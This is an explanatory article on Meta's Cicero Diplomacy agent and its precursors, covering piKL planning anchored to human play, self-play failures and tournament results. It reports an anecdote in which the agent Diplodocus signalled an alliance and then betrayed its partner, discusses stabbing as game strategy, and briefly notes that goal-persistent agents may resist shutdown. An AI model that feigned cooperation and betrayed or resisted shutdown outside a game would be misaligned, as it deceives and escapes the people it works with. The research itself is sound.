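# Cicero in Diplomacy: planning close to human play, and alliances that last one game

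## The game of Diplomacy and the question Cicero raises

Cicero is an AI system built by a team at Meta to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game that consists mostly of making agreements and then keeping or breaking them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) presented it as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance at the game. Cicero's planner chooses moves with an algorithm called piKL, which weighs expected score against closeness to human play, and a language model turns the planned moves into messages to the other players. In the late summer and autumn of 2022, Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league, using anonymous accounts, and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

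### How the game works

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in the 1950s as a simulation of the rivalries before the First World War. The board is a map of Europe divided into 75 regions, and each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. They compete for the 34 regions that contain a supply centre. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so players can build units when they gain centres and must remove units when they lose them. Every power starts with three centres except Russia, which has four, and the other twelve start unowned. A player who reaches 18 centres wins outright.

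The game begins in 1901, and each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. In each turn, the players negotiate, then secretly write orders for all their units, and everybody's orders take effect at the same moment. Ownership of the centres changes only after the fall turn. The talks are private, and Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) lets players say anything they wish and even draw up written treaties, but no agreement is binding. There are no dice, so once the players have drawn lots for their countries, they are uncertain only about what the other six will do.

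Players need each other because of the rule on support. Every unit has a strength of one, so an army attacking alone cannot dislodge a single defending unit. To break the tie, a second unit has to give up its own move and support the attack, which adds one to the attack's strength. The supporting unit must be able to reach the contested region, but it can belong to any player.

Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and wants Munich, a German supply centre with a German army in it. If the French army attacks Munich alone, it fails. But if Italy orders its army in Tyrolia, which also borders Munich, to support the attack, France wins two against one. The French army takes Munich, and the German army must retreat or disband. If this happens in a fall turn, France gains a centre and Germany loses one.

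Italy has gained nothing on the board. It may have helped because France promised to stay out of the Mediterranean next year, but France can break that promise. Italy could have broken its own promise by ordering the army in Tyrolia to stand still or to support the German defence, and France would have found out only on seeing the orders. Austria can also wreck the plan by moving an army from Vienna against Tyrolia, which cuts the Italian support even if the move fails, so France or Italy needs to talk to Austria first. Players call it a stab when someone breaks an agreement by attacking an ally. Stabs are legal and common, but Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* warn that a player who lies consistently will end up with no willing allies.

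In full-press Diplomacy, players can negotiate freely in private. In the no-press variant, or "gunboat", they only submit orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compares the two using a large archive of human games. It counts the supports that players gave to another power's units, and how many were effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them. The share of all supports that went to foreign units was nearly the same, 14.7% in no-press games and 14.4% in full-press ones. But only 7.7% of those foreign supports were effective in no-press games, against 23.6% in full-press ones. The comparison is observational, and people who choose to play without messages may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if players need conversation to make their support effective.

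### How Cicero's games were scored

Most games end without anyone reaching 18 centres. The survivors agree to a draw, or a tournament sets a closing date, and then some rule has to divide up the result. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, after eight game years, which allows sixteen rounds of negotiation. A player who reached 18 centres before then took 100% of the score and left the others with 0. Otherwise each player's share was proportional to the square of that player's centres:

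share of player *i* = (centres of *i*)² ÷ (sum of everyone's squared centres)

Take a game that ends with the centres split 10, 8, 6, 5, 5, 0 and 0. The squares add up to 250.

| Centres | Squared | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 40% |
| 8 | 64 | 25.6% |
| 6 | 36 | 14.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 10% |
| 5 | 25 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

If shares were proportional to the number of centres, the leader would get 29.4%. Squaring rewards big positions, and it also means that one player's conquest can reduce the shares of players who weren't involved. If the leader takes one more centre from the player with eight, the squares add up to 256. The leader's share rises to 47.3% and the victim's drops to 19.1%, but the share of the player with six centres also falls, from 14.4% to 14.1%, even though that player has lost no centres. The effect is small for one centre and grows as the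 leader does, until at 18 centres everyone else gets nothing. This gives the other players a reason to combine against whoever is ahead.

The seven shares always add up to 100%, so the average seat earns one seventh, about 14.3%. The game is zero-sum across all seven players, so what some gain, others lose. But any two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, which is why alliances form. The fixed end date complicates these alliances, because everyone knows that after the fall of 1908 no turns remain in which to repay a favour or punish a stab.

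### Terms from machine learning and game theory

A *policy* is a probability distribution over the actions a player may take in a situation. In the example above, Italy's policy might be to support France with probability 60%, stand still with 30% and attack France with 10%. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the final score each player can expect from a position, which lets a planner evaluate the position without playing every line out to the end. Cicero's value function takes in the board and the recent moves, but not the conversation, and outputs an expected share for each of the seven powers.

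Programs often learn both through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. In *self-play*, the program practices against copies of itself. This has worked extremely well in chess, Go and two-player poker, and theory helps explain why. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, certain self-play methods converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the game is balanced, a player who follows such a policy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

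This no longer works with three players, as a very small game shows. In *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers*, Loeb considers a version of Nim in which three people take turns removing stones from two piles, one holding one stone and the other two. Each player takes as many stones as they like from a single pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Carol. If Ann clears either pile, Bob takes everything that is left and wins. If she takes a single stone from the pile of two, Bob has to take one of the two remaining stones and Carol gets the last. So Ann can't win, but she decides who does, and you can't work out whom she'll pick by analysing the stones. Her choice depends on what she thinks of Bob and Carol, and perhaps on what they have said to her. Loeb gives a rough probabilistic argument that nearly all positions in large multi-player games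 are like this, and concludes that such games make negotiation necessary.

Self-play has another weakness in games where players must cooperate. Copies of a program can settle on conventions that work among themselves but mean nothing to a person. Bakhtin and colleagues point to earlier work in which agents that learned to communicate through self-play did well at their task using a language no human could interpret.

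The obvious remedy is to learn from people. An *imitation policy* is a policy trained to predict what people did in recorded games, a method that researchers also call behavioural cloning. It picks up human conventions along with human mistakes. Cicero's designers wanted to improve on such a policy without straying too far from it, and for that they needed a measure of how far a policy has strayed. They used the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy π and an imitation policy τ it is

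KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(*a*) · log( π(*a*) / τ(*a*) ),

where the sum runs over the possible actions *a*. Imagine that people in Italy's position support France 80% of the time and attack it 20% of the time. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. One that attacks half the time has a divergence of 0.22, using natural logarithms, and one that always attacks has 1.61. If a policy gives any weight to an action that the imitation policy rules out completely, the divergence is infinite.

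### Earlier programs

Loeb repeats a legend that a program played in the first postal game of Diplomacy, in 1963, and was eliminated by the game year 1903. He considers Diplomat, developed at the Hebrew University in the late 1980s, the first serious attempt to automate the game. In *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment*, Kraus and Lehmann described a program that could make proposals to other powers and answer theirs. It had to choose intermediate goals and either explain them to potential allies or hide them. Its designers organised it like a government. According to *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), it had a Prime Minister, a Ministry of Defense, a Foreign Office, a Headquarters and an Intelligence module, and it consistently played better than human players.

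That success did not carry over to later hand-written negotiators. Jonge, Baarslag and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy*, examined the algorithms submitted to two editions of a competition. None did significantly better than a baseline agent that didn't negotiate. They also gave experimental evidence that forming coalitions matters in Diplomacy, so the problem seems to have been the negotiators rather than the game.

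The first neural network for the game, also from 2019, was DipNet, by Paquette and colleagues. It played no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk to each other, and learned to predict players' orders from an archive of more than 150,000 human games. It was clearly stronger than Albert, the best of the rule-based programs. A single DipNet among six Alberts won 28.9% of its games outright, while a single Albert among six DipNets won 5.8%. The researchers then trained a second version further by self-play. Its overall rating was about the same, but it cooperated less well. When each version played against copies of itself, 10.2% of the imitation version's supports for other powers were effective, compared with 5.3% of the self-play version's.

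By 2022 Meta had a far better no-press agent, Diplodocus, which used no language at all. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of a game in which it in effect made an ally and then betrayed him. The account is by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. He played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on it moved into one of his home centres, which usually looks like an act of war in no-press games. Then it built fleets and kept ordering supports for his units that served no tactical purpose, which he took as an offer to work together. He accepted and left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

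### Allies for one game

People who are good at making allies in Diplomacy may meet the same opponents again next month, and they learned what an ally is outside the game. Cicero could also make allies, at least well enough to do well against such people, but its planner pursued a score that was final at the end of the game year 1908. Nothing that happened in a later game could add to it. Can a system be skilled at making allies if its objective and planning favour no outcome beyond the end of the game?

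The answer bears on a dispute about whether useful AI needs lasting goals. One side expects that any system able to do long, strategic work among people will have to be an agent whose goals persist from one task to the next. Such goals are also much of what makes advanced AI worrying, since an agent with a goal that extends into next year has a reason to gather resources now, resist shutdown and cultivate people who might help it. Others, including Eric Drexler, who argues for AI as a collection of bounded services, think developers can build systems that do this work without persistent goals. Negotiation looks like a hard case for this second view because alliances depend largely on how the parties expect each other to behave later. A system that negotiates well with an objective that ends at a fixed date is therefore evidence that skill at alliances doesn't require an open-ended concern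 for the future.

The strength of the evidence depends on where Cicero's skill came from. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn, and did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. Making allies may take less foresight than it seems to, or Cicero may have learned that foresight from its training data, which included 40,408 games with nearly 13 million messages between human players. Those players had reputations, grudges, and habits of returning favours that they had formed over many games. If Cicero mostly copied how they treated allies, it shows that a system can use such habits without the long-term concerns that produced them, but not that a system could have worked out those habits for itself with nothing to care about beyond the game's end in 1908.

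## Planning that stays close to human play

Cicero's planner came out of several years of work on no-press Diplomacy, where Meta's researchers could study how to choose moves without dealing with messages. The planning algorithm, piKL, was meant to use search to find strong moves while drawing on human games to stay compatible with human players.

### Why self-play can fail with partners

Self-play works in two-player zero-sum games. Such a game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds or how the opponent learned the game.

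It matters a great deal with partners. Suppose France, with its army in Burgundy, and Italy, with its army in Tyrolia, would both gain if Germany lost Munich, whichever of them took it. One army has to attack and the other has to support it.

| | Italy supports a French attack | Italy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | France takes Munich | Both attacks fail |
| **France supports an Italian attack** | Nobody attacks | Italy takes Munich |

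Both successful combinations are stable because a player who departs from either one alone makes the attack fail. One group of players might get used to France attacking and another to Italy attacking, and each group would do well among its own members. Someone who moved from one group to the other would keep supporting attacks that never came. Self-play will settle on some convention, but nothing in the rules favours the one people use. Bakhtin and colleagues point out in the Cicero paper that even infinite computing power would not guarantee a policy that does well with people.

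Self-play has also produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate, so the number of players is not the whole problem.

### An agent that never saw a human game

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. An action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders for all of a player's units, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions, far too many to examine. So on each turn one neural network proposes a short list of actions for every player, and a second network serves as the value function. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed actions, plays its own strategy from that equilibrium, and uses the result to train both networks. To find good actions that the first network did not propose, DORA changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in a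 promising action.

The team first tried this on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the 18-centre target. Five leading players of the variant on the website webDiplomacy, including the top-ranked one, played 26 counted games against DORA and could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged a score of 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. DORA was clearly better than the best human players, but a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

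In the seven-player game, the team placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents should average one-seventh, or 14.3%. The main benchmark was SearchBot, by Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021), which learned from human games and searched one turn ahead. It had ranked in the top 2% of human players in anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy site. The team also tested a hybrid whose networks were trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

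| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Hybrid | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Hybrid | 2.2% |

SearchBot does badly among six DORAs, so DORA is not simply a weak player. Stronger evidence comes from two runs of DORA that used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seed. Each did badly among copies of the other. Different conventions can explain why both runs lose as the outsider, which a difference in skill can't.

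The hybrid did far better among SearchBots, so starting from human play helps. But the benefit shrank with further training. The hybrid's score among SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000, even though it drew its candidate actions during training from a fixed network trained on human games. A version that also let this network change had fallen to 18.6% after 300,000 updates. All of these opponents were programs, though SearchBot and the hybrid had learned from human games. DORA played against people a year later.

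### The piKL rule

To stop this drift, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, brought the human policy into the calculation at every turn, instead of using it only as a starting point. Their planner, piKL, takes an imitation policy τ as its *anchor policy* and charges each player for departing from it. The player's usual objective is the expected score *u*. In piKL it becomes

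*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ),

where λ, the *anchor strength*, sets the price of each unit of divergence. At λ = 0 the planner ignores human habits, and as λ grows without limit it does nothing but imitate.

Suppose for a moment that the other players' policies are fixed, so that each action *a* has a known expected score *Q*(*a*). The planner then looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ π(*a*)·*Q*(*a*) − λ · Σ π(*a*) · log( π(*a*) / τ(*a*) ).

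At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. That happens only if *Q*(*a*) − λ · log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) is the same for every action, and rearranging gives

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp( *Q*(*a*)/λ ).

For each action, the planner multiplies the probability that people would choose it by a factor that grows exponentially with its expected score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

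In the last section's example, people in Italy's position support France 80% of the time and attack it 20%. Suppose Italy can expect a final share of 0.20 if it supports France and 0.25 if it attacks. piKL multiplies the human odds of an attack, which are 1 to 4, by exp(0.05/λ).

| λ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (pure imitation) | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 23% |
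| 0.1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 0.03 | 5.29 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 97% |

At λ = 0.03, Italy does better by mixing its actions than by always attacking or copying people exactly, even though attacking is worth more. Always attacking has an expected value of 0.25, but its divergence of 1.61 brings a penalty of 0.0483, leaving 0.2017. Copying people exactly has no penalty and an expected value of 0.2100. Attacking 57% of the time has an expected value of 0.2285 and a penalty of 0.0099, leaving 0.2186.

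λ is in the same units as the score, and it works roughly as a threshold. At λ = 0.03, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies an action's odds by only 1.4, while an advantage of 0.10 multiplies them by 28. So the planner mostly leaves people's habits alone where little is at stake and overrides them where a habit is expensive. That suits a game of conventions. If the two ways of taking Munich are worth about the same, the anchor decides between them, and it picks the one people would pick.

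### Seven players at once

In a real game the other policies aren't fixed. Italy's best action depends on what France will do and the reverse. piKL therefore plans for all seven players together. It samples up to 30 likely actions for each of them from the imitation policy and then plays the turn over and over in simulation. On each iteration it gives every player a policy and draws an action from it. It then works out what each of a player's candidate actions would have scored against the actions just drawn for the other six, and updates the average *Q*(*a*) for that action. The policy on iteration *t* is

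π*ₜ*(*a*) ∝ exp( ( *Qₜ₋₁*(*a*) + λ · log τ(*a*) ) / ( κ*ₜ₋₁* + λ ) ).

The extra term κ is a temperature that shrinks over the iterations, so that the first few samples don't change the policy too much. Once κ is negligible, the rule is the same as before. Without the anchor terms, the rule is a standard algorithm called hedge.

In the Diplomacy experiments, the planner runs 512 iterations and outputs each player's average policy across all of them. It uses the average because policies that react to each other can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, while their average settles down. The output covers the agent and the other six players, so the same calculation chooses the agent's move and predicts everyone else's.

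Jacob and colleagues proved that, with any number of players, each player's average regret under piKL goes to zero. This means that in hindsight, and counting the penalty, no single fixed policy would have done noticeably better than the sequence of policies the player used. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies also converge to a Nash equilibrium of the game with the penalties included, which is close to an equilibrium of the original game when λ is small. Seven-player Diplomacy has no such convergence guarantee, so the case for piKL there rests on experiments.

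They also proved that the average policy stays near the anchor, with a long-run divergence of at most the range of possible scores divided by λ. This limit is very loose. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.03, it is about 33, while an Italy that always attacks has a divergence of only 1.61.

### Does the anchor make play more human, and does it cost strength?

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in four games. They measured how human-like a policy was by counting how often its most likely move matched the one a person played in recorded games.

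For chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, the standard way to explore lines of play in such games. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this search already balances expected score against divergence from a starting policy, though with the two distributions in the KL term swapped. One setting of the search therefore controls this balance, as λ does. For chess they started from Maia, a family of models that imitate players of a given rating. The model for players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves without search and 54.3% with it. The version with search also scored 88% against the version without. In Go, search raised the accuracy of a model trained on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%, and the version with search won about 88% of its games against the version without.

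Search improved prediction slightly, although it could have reduced it. This is probably because people plan too, and a model that only imitates their moves misses some of that planning. Consistent with this, search added just 0.2 points for players rated around 1100 but 2.2 points for the 1900 group in the slowest games, where they had time to think. Weakening the anchor further let the chess program score 94% against plain Maia but lowered its prediction accuracy to 52.4%.

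Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25. The imitation policy, trained on about 236,000 two-player games, predicted 63.6% of human moves, while search without an anchor predicted 25.3%. With λ = 10 (a large number only because Hanabi scores are large), anchored search predicted moves about as well as imitation. When playing with a copy of itself, it averaged 15.2 points, compared with 8.8 for imitation. Much of this gain came from avoiding random slips. When both policies always chose their most likely move, imitation scored 19.7 and anchored search scored 22.0. Nobody tested these policies with human partners, so the Hanabi result shows only that a planner can keep human signalling habits and make fewer blunders.

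In no-press Diplomacy, the researchers placed one piKL agent among six copies of the imitation policy.

| λ | piKL's average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| 0 (plain hedge) | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation learning and played moderately better. At λ = 0.001, it played better than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders, and the hybrid predicted 37.8%.

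A light anchor improved the agent's results against opponents who play like people. Against a mixed pool of eight agents, it helped little. At λ = 0.001, piKL scored 32.9% and the best agent without an anchor scored 31.3%. At λ = 0.01, piKL scored 29.9%, slightly below the 31.7% of the best agent without an anchor.

### A population of players

In these results, no single λ both predicts people well and plays well. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this tradeoff by dropping the assumption that every player has the same λ. In their version, DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), each player draws a λ from a probability distribution on every iteration and uses the corresponding policy.

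One can read the distribution as a population of player types, in which players with a higher λ rely more on habit and less on calculation. Suppose Italy is equally likely to have λ = 0.1 or λ = 0.01. It attacks France 29% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second, so France should expect an attack about 63% of the time.

A single λ could produce that figure too, but it would handle big mistakes differently. If a blunder scores 0.3 less than the best action, piKL divides its odds by about 22,000 when λ = 0.03, which effectively rules it out, but by only 20 when λ = 0.1. A population that includes some habitual players therefore allows for the occasional terrible move, as any prediction of human play should.

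The agent can play differently from the population it expects to meet. Diplodocus, the agent built on this method, planned each turn by assuming that each player's λ was equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, then chose its own move with λ = 0.0001. In the calculation, the other players treated Diplodocus as one more draw from the population, much as real opponents would. For the opening turn, the designers instead had it use λ = 0.01 and assume a population that played more by habit, so that its first moves would be varied and more like those of human players.

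At one extreme of this scheme, the agent has λ = 0 and assumes that all other players follow the imitation policy, so it plays the best response to that policy. But an imitation policy blunders more than people do, and an agent trained against it learns to rely on those blunders. The team built such an agent, BRBot, for comparison.

### From planner to training loop

The first version of piKL used a policy and a value function learned from human games. The value function estimates how a position will turn out when people of mixed ability play on from it, mistakes included. It may rate a position as lost because most people in the recorded games lost from there, even if a careful player could hold it.

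Bakhtin and colleagues therefore put DiL-piKL inside DORA's self-play loop. On each turn of a training game, the policy network proposes actions, and DiL-piKL computes policies for all seven players using the current value function. The program then updates its estimate *V* of the present position *s*:

*V*(*s*) ← (1 − α)·*V*(*s*) + α·( *r* + γ · expected *V* of the next position ).

Here *r* is any reward received on the way (in Diplomacy, the final score when the game ends), α is the learning rate, and γ is a factor that can discount later rewards. The expectation is over actions, weighted by the probabilities that DiL-piKL assigns them. In practice the value function is a neural network, and training moves its output toward the right-hand side. The policy network learns to propose the actions to which DiL-piKL gave high probability, and the improved networks play the next games.

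The anchor policy stays fixed while the other networks learn, so every plan is penalized for departing from the same record of human play, a constraint the hybrid lacked. Other systems had used similar penalties, among them AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, but mostly to help a program explore during training. In Diplodocus the penalty also keeps the predictions of other players realistic. The resulting value function reflects how a position tends to end when the players have human habits but make fewer blunders.

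The team trained Diplodocus-Low in a population with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High in one with values of 0.01 and 0.1. As training continued, Diplodocus-High scored better against human-like programs and still predicted human moves well. DORA and a hybrid without the anchor did much worse on both measures.

### The tournament

The researchers then organised a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The players were anonymous, and they knew that one of the seven was a program but not which. They had five minutes per turn. From 1909 on, each game year brought a 20% chance that the game would end, rising to 40% in 1913, so players couldn't be sure which turn was the last. To discourage collusion, the organisers paid people by the hour and not by results.

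The table also gives each program's average score in a separate test against a mixed population of other programs. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human or not, who played at least five tournament games. It uses Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from their results and the strength of their opponents.

| Agent | Score against programs | Score against people | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
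| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

A person with 13 games came second, with an average of 25%. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus, but one had played two games and the other only one. The contractor who ran the games also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so earlier than the rules intended.

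With 50 games per program, the standard errors in the games against people are 3 to 4 percentage points. Diplodocus-High's 27% is well above both DORA's result and the 14.3% average for a seat. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be due to chance, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, and so could the gap between Diplodocus and the best people. The games against people are therefore good evidence that a program needs human data to excel against them, but weaker evidence that DiL-piKL is the best way to use that data. The comparison among programs is more convincing on that point.

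DORA's 13% was also competitive against a mixed group of people, so "failure" is too strong a word. But the same method had beaten the best human specialists in the two-player game.

### What the anchor buys and what it costs

Three expert players reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. Each named one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest and one as the program they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Their complaints about DORA were more consistent. They said it started fights with too many neighbours at once, and one expert thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness, because it played as if people it had provoked would still do whatever was best for themselves. BRBot offered support to nearly everyone, which one expert considered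 no better than offering it to nobody.

Diplodocus avoids much of this mainly because human play shapes its predictions of the other six players and its value function, which was trained on games among human-like players. Human play has little direct influence on its own moves. At λ = 0.0001 the penalty for departing from human play is close to zero, and in the example above Diplodocus would attack France almost every time. If people tend to return support and retaliate against a stab, the planner gives a higher value to offering support and a lower value to stabbing. Diplodocus can learn this without any term in its objective for loyalty or revenge. So at least in the game without messages, its skill is more than mimicry, because it plans its own moves and relies on human games to predict how other people will play.

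The first limit of planning close to human play is that piKL can hardly discover a good move that people overlook. Suppose an attack is worth 0.05 more than the alternatives, but people play it only once in a thousand games. At λ = 0.03, piKL would play it about once in 200 games, and even at λ = 0.01, only 13% of the time. If the anchor gives a move zero probability, piKL won't play it at any λ above zero. Lowering λ for the agent's own moves helps, but the agent will still underestimate the chance that someone else finds the move.

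The anchor also carries over people's errors and norms, including some norms they may have formed in relationships longer than one game. The planner can distinguish a useful convention from a common mistake only by their effects on the expected score, so it keeps both when those effects are small compared with λ.

The anchor also describes how people play in general. One expert found that Diplodocus-High kept seeking an alliance with a player who had already refused, when it should have looked for another ally. Another liked how Diplodocus-Low signalled its alliances but thought it reconsidered them every turn, so that it sometimes abandoned a partner before they had benefited from cooperating. One would expect this from a planner that solves each turn afresh. Its anchor depends on the board and the recent orders, which are the only information no-press players have. In full-press Diplomacy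 people also make promises, so Cicero needed an anchor that depended on the conversation too.

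## How Cicero plans a turn around what has been said

Cicero's planner keeps the main structure of Diplodocus. It looks one turn ahead, predicts the other players' orders with DiL-piKL, and scores the resulting positions with a value function from self-play. The players' messages affect this calculation through the anchor policy. Cicero repeats the calculation whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the last action it calculated when the turn ends. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes the full procedure.

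Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and has an army in Tyrolia. It has offered to support a French attack on Munich, and France has accepted. Germany, which holds Munich, has heard nothing about this.

### From the conversation to 35 candidates

The anchor policy is a language model that writes orders as text. The designers took a model they had already trained to predict Diplomacy messages, then trained it to predict players' orders at the end of a turn. Its input includes the messages, the board, the recent orders and a rating of the player's skill. It predicts all seven players' orders from one player's point of view, because players can't see conversations between other players. If that player is Italy, for example, the input includes the messages between Italy and France but not those between France and Germany.

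The input also has a length limit. Members of the Cicero team, answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, said the model usually takes in only a few turns of messages. A promise made several game years earlier therefore has no direct effect on the anchor policy, though it may have influenced the current position on the board.

Cicero draws 30 actions for each player from the anchor policy. Sampling from a language model is slow, and it would miss good actions that people seldom play. So Cicero also draws up to 1,024 samples from a second policy, which was learned through self-play, takes no messages as input and needs much less compute. It keeps the 30 actions most likely under this second policy and looks up their probabilities under the anchor policy. Of the 60 actions, it keeps the 35 with the highest anchor probability. These 35, with their relative probabilities,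 replace the anchor policy in the rest of the calculation. A strong action can still be dropped here if its anchor probability is very low.

A player can get an unexpected action onto the list by proposing it, because the proposal makes the action more probable under the anchor policy. In fast games, Cicero updated an existing list by drawing ten more actions for itself and for each player who had spoken since its last message, then recalculating all the probabilities. According to MetaAI_Official, Cicero would evaluate a suggested move like any other and play it if it was good.

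### One calculation for each conversation

Diplodocus made a single calculation for all seven players, which is reasonable when they all have the same information but goes wrong when they talk privately. If Italy's plan to support France went into a single calculation, Germany's simulated policy would adapt to it as though Germany had overheard the plan. Cicero would then expect a better defence of Munich than it was likely to meet, and might drop a good plan.

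Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL six times, each time for itself and one other player. In the run with France, the anchor policies for both sides depend on what Italy and France have said to each other, so an attack with Italian support is likely. In the run with Germany, they depend on the conversation between Italy and Germany, so the simulated Germany has to prepare for whatever Italy might plausibly do after that conversation and can't respond to a deal it doesn't know about.

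Each run has 256 iterations. In each, Cicero draws a λ for itself and another for its counterpart, then draws an action for each from the matching piKL policy. Given those two actions, the self-play policy fills in orders for the other five players. The value function estimates what the resulting position is worth to both players, and piKL updates their policies as before. The run gives Cicero a predicted policy for that one counterpart.

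This is a compromise. Austria's messages to Italy affect the orders that Cicero assumes for Austria only in the run with Austria, not in the run with France.

### Joining the predictions

Predicting the six other players' moves separately ignores the deals they make with each other. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Germany privately agrees to support a French move to either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't see which region they chose, but its predictions should match the German support to the French move.

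The self-play policy can supply this pattern because it predicts all the players' orders together. Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of actions from its separate predictions and gives each a weight:

weight = (probability of the combination under the self-play policy) ÷ (product of each action's own probability under that policy)

A weight above 1 means the actions occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose that under the self-play policy, France and Germany each choose the Ruhr half the time, and their choices match 90% of the time. Each matching pair then has a probability of 45%, compared with 25% by chance, so its weight is 1.8. Each mismatched pair has a weight of 0.2. Suppose also that France's messages to Cicero have raised the predicted chance that France moves to the Ruhr to 80%, while Germany has revealed nothing about its move.

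| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Separate predictions | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 40% | 1.8 | 72% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 40% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Munich | Munich | 10% | 1.8 | 18% |

The two players' orders now match 90% of the time. The chance that Germany supports a move to the Ruhr has also risen from 50% to 74%, only because of what France said. But the weights reflect how players in such a position usually coordinate, and Cicero can't detect whether this France and this Germany have fallen out in private.

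### Choosing Cicero's own action

Cicero now has a prediction of what the other six players will do together. From its own candidates it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ · log τ(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is the expected score against that prediction, τ(*a*) is the action's probability under the anchor policy, and λ = 0.003. This is the action that the piKL rule of the last section makes most probable. Diplodocus played from a distribution, but Cicero commits to one action so that its messages and its orders can agree.

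The second term is small. If the anchor policy makes one action ten times as likely as another, the advantage is worth 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007 on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. An action that fits the conversation wins when the alternatives are about as good, and loses when something else is clearly better. (The same term puts a small price on breaking a promise.)

When every action has the same expected score, as when Cicero is certain to lose, the anchor policy alone determines its move. Noam Brown, answering as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero would then try to play as a person would, which might include retaliating against whoever had attacked it. Cicero's objective doesn't reward revenge, so it would retaliate only because people in lost positions do.

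Cicero had to do all this within five-minute turns. Producing one message took 10 to 30 seconds, so Cicero used a separate machine for each conversation and another to keep its orders up to date. If each conversation's machine had restarted whenever any player wrote, Cicero might never have finished a message, so it restarted only when the player in that conversation wrote. As a result, a message to France could be based on a plan that missed something Germany had said moments before.

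### Why Cicero expects more habit from others

To predict the other players, Cicero draws λ from six equally likely values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. It uses a λ of 0.003 for its own choice, and only the lowest of the six values is below that.

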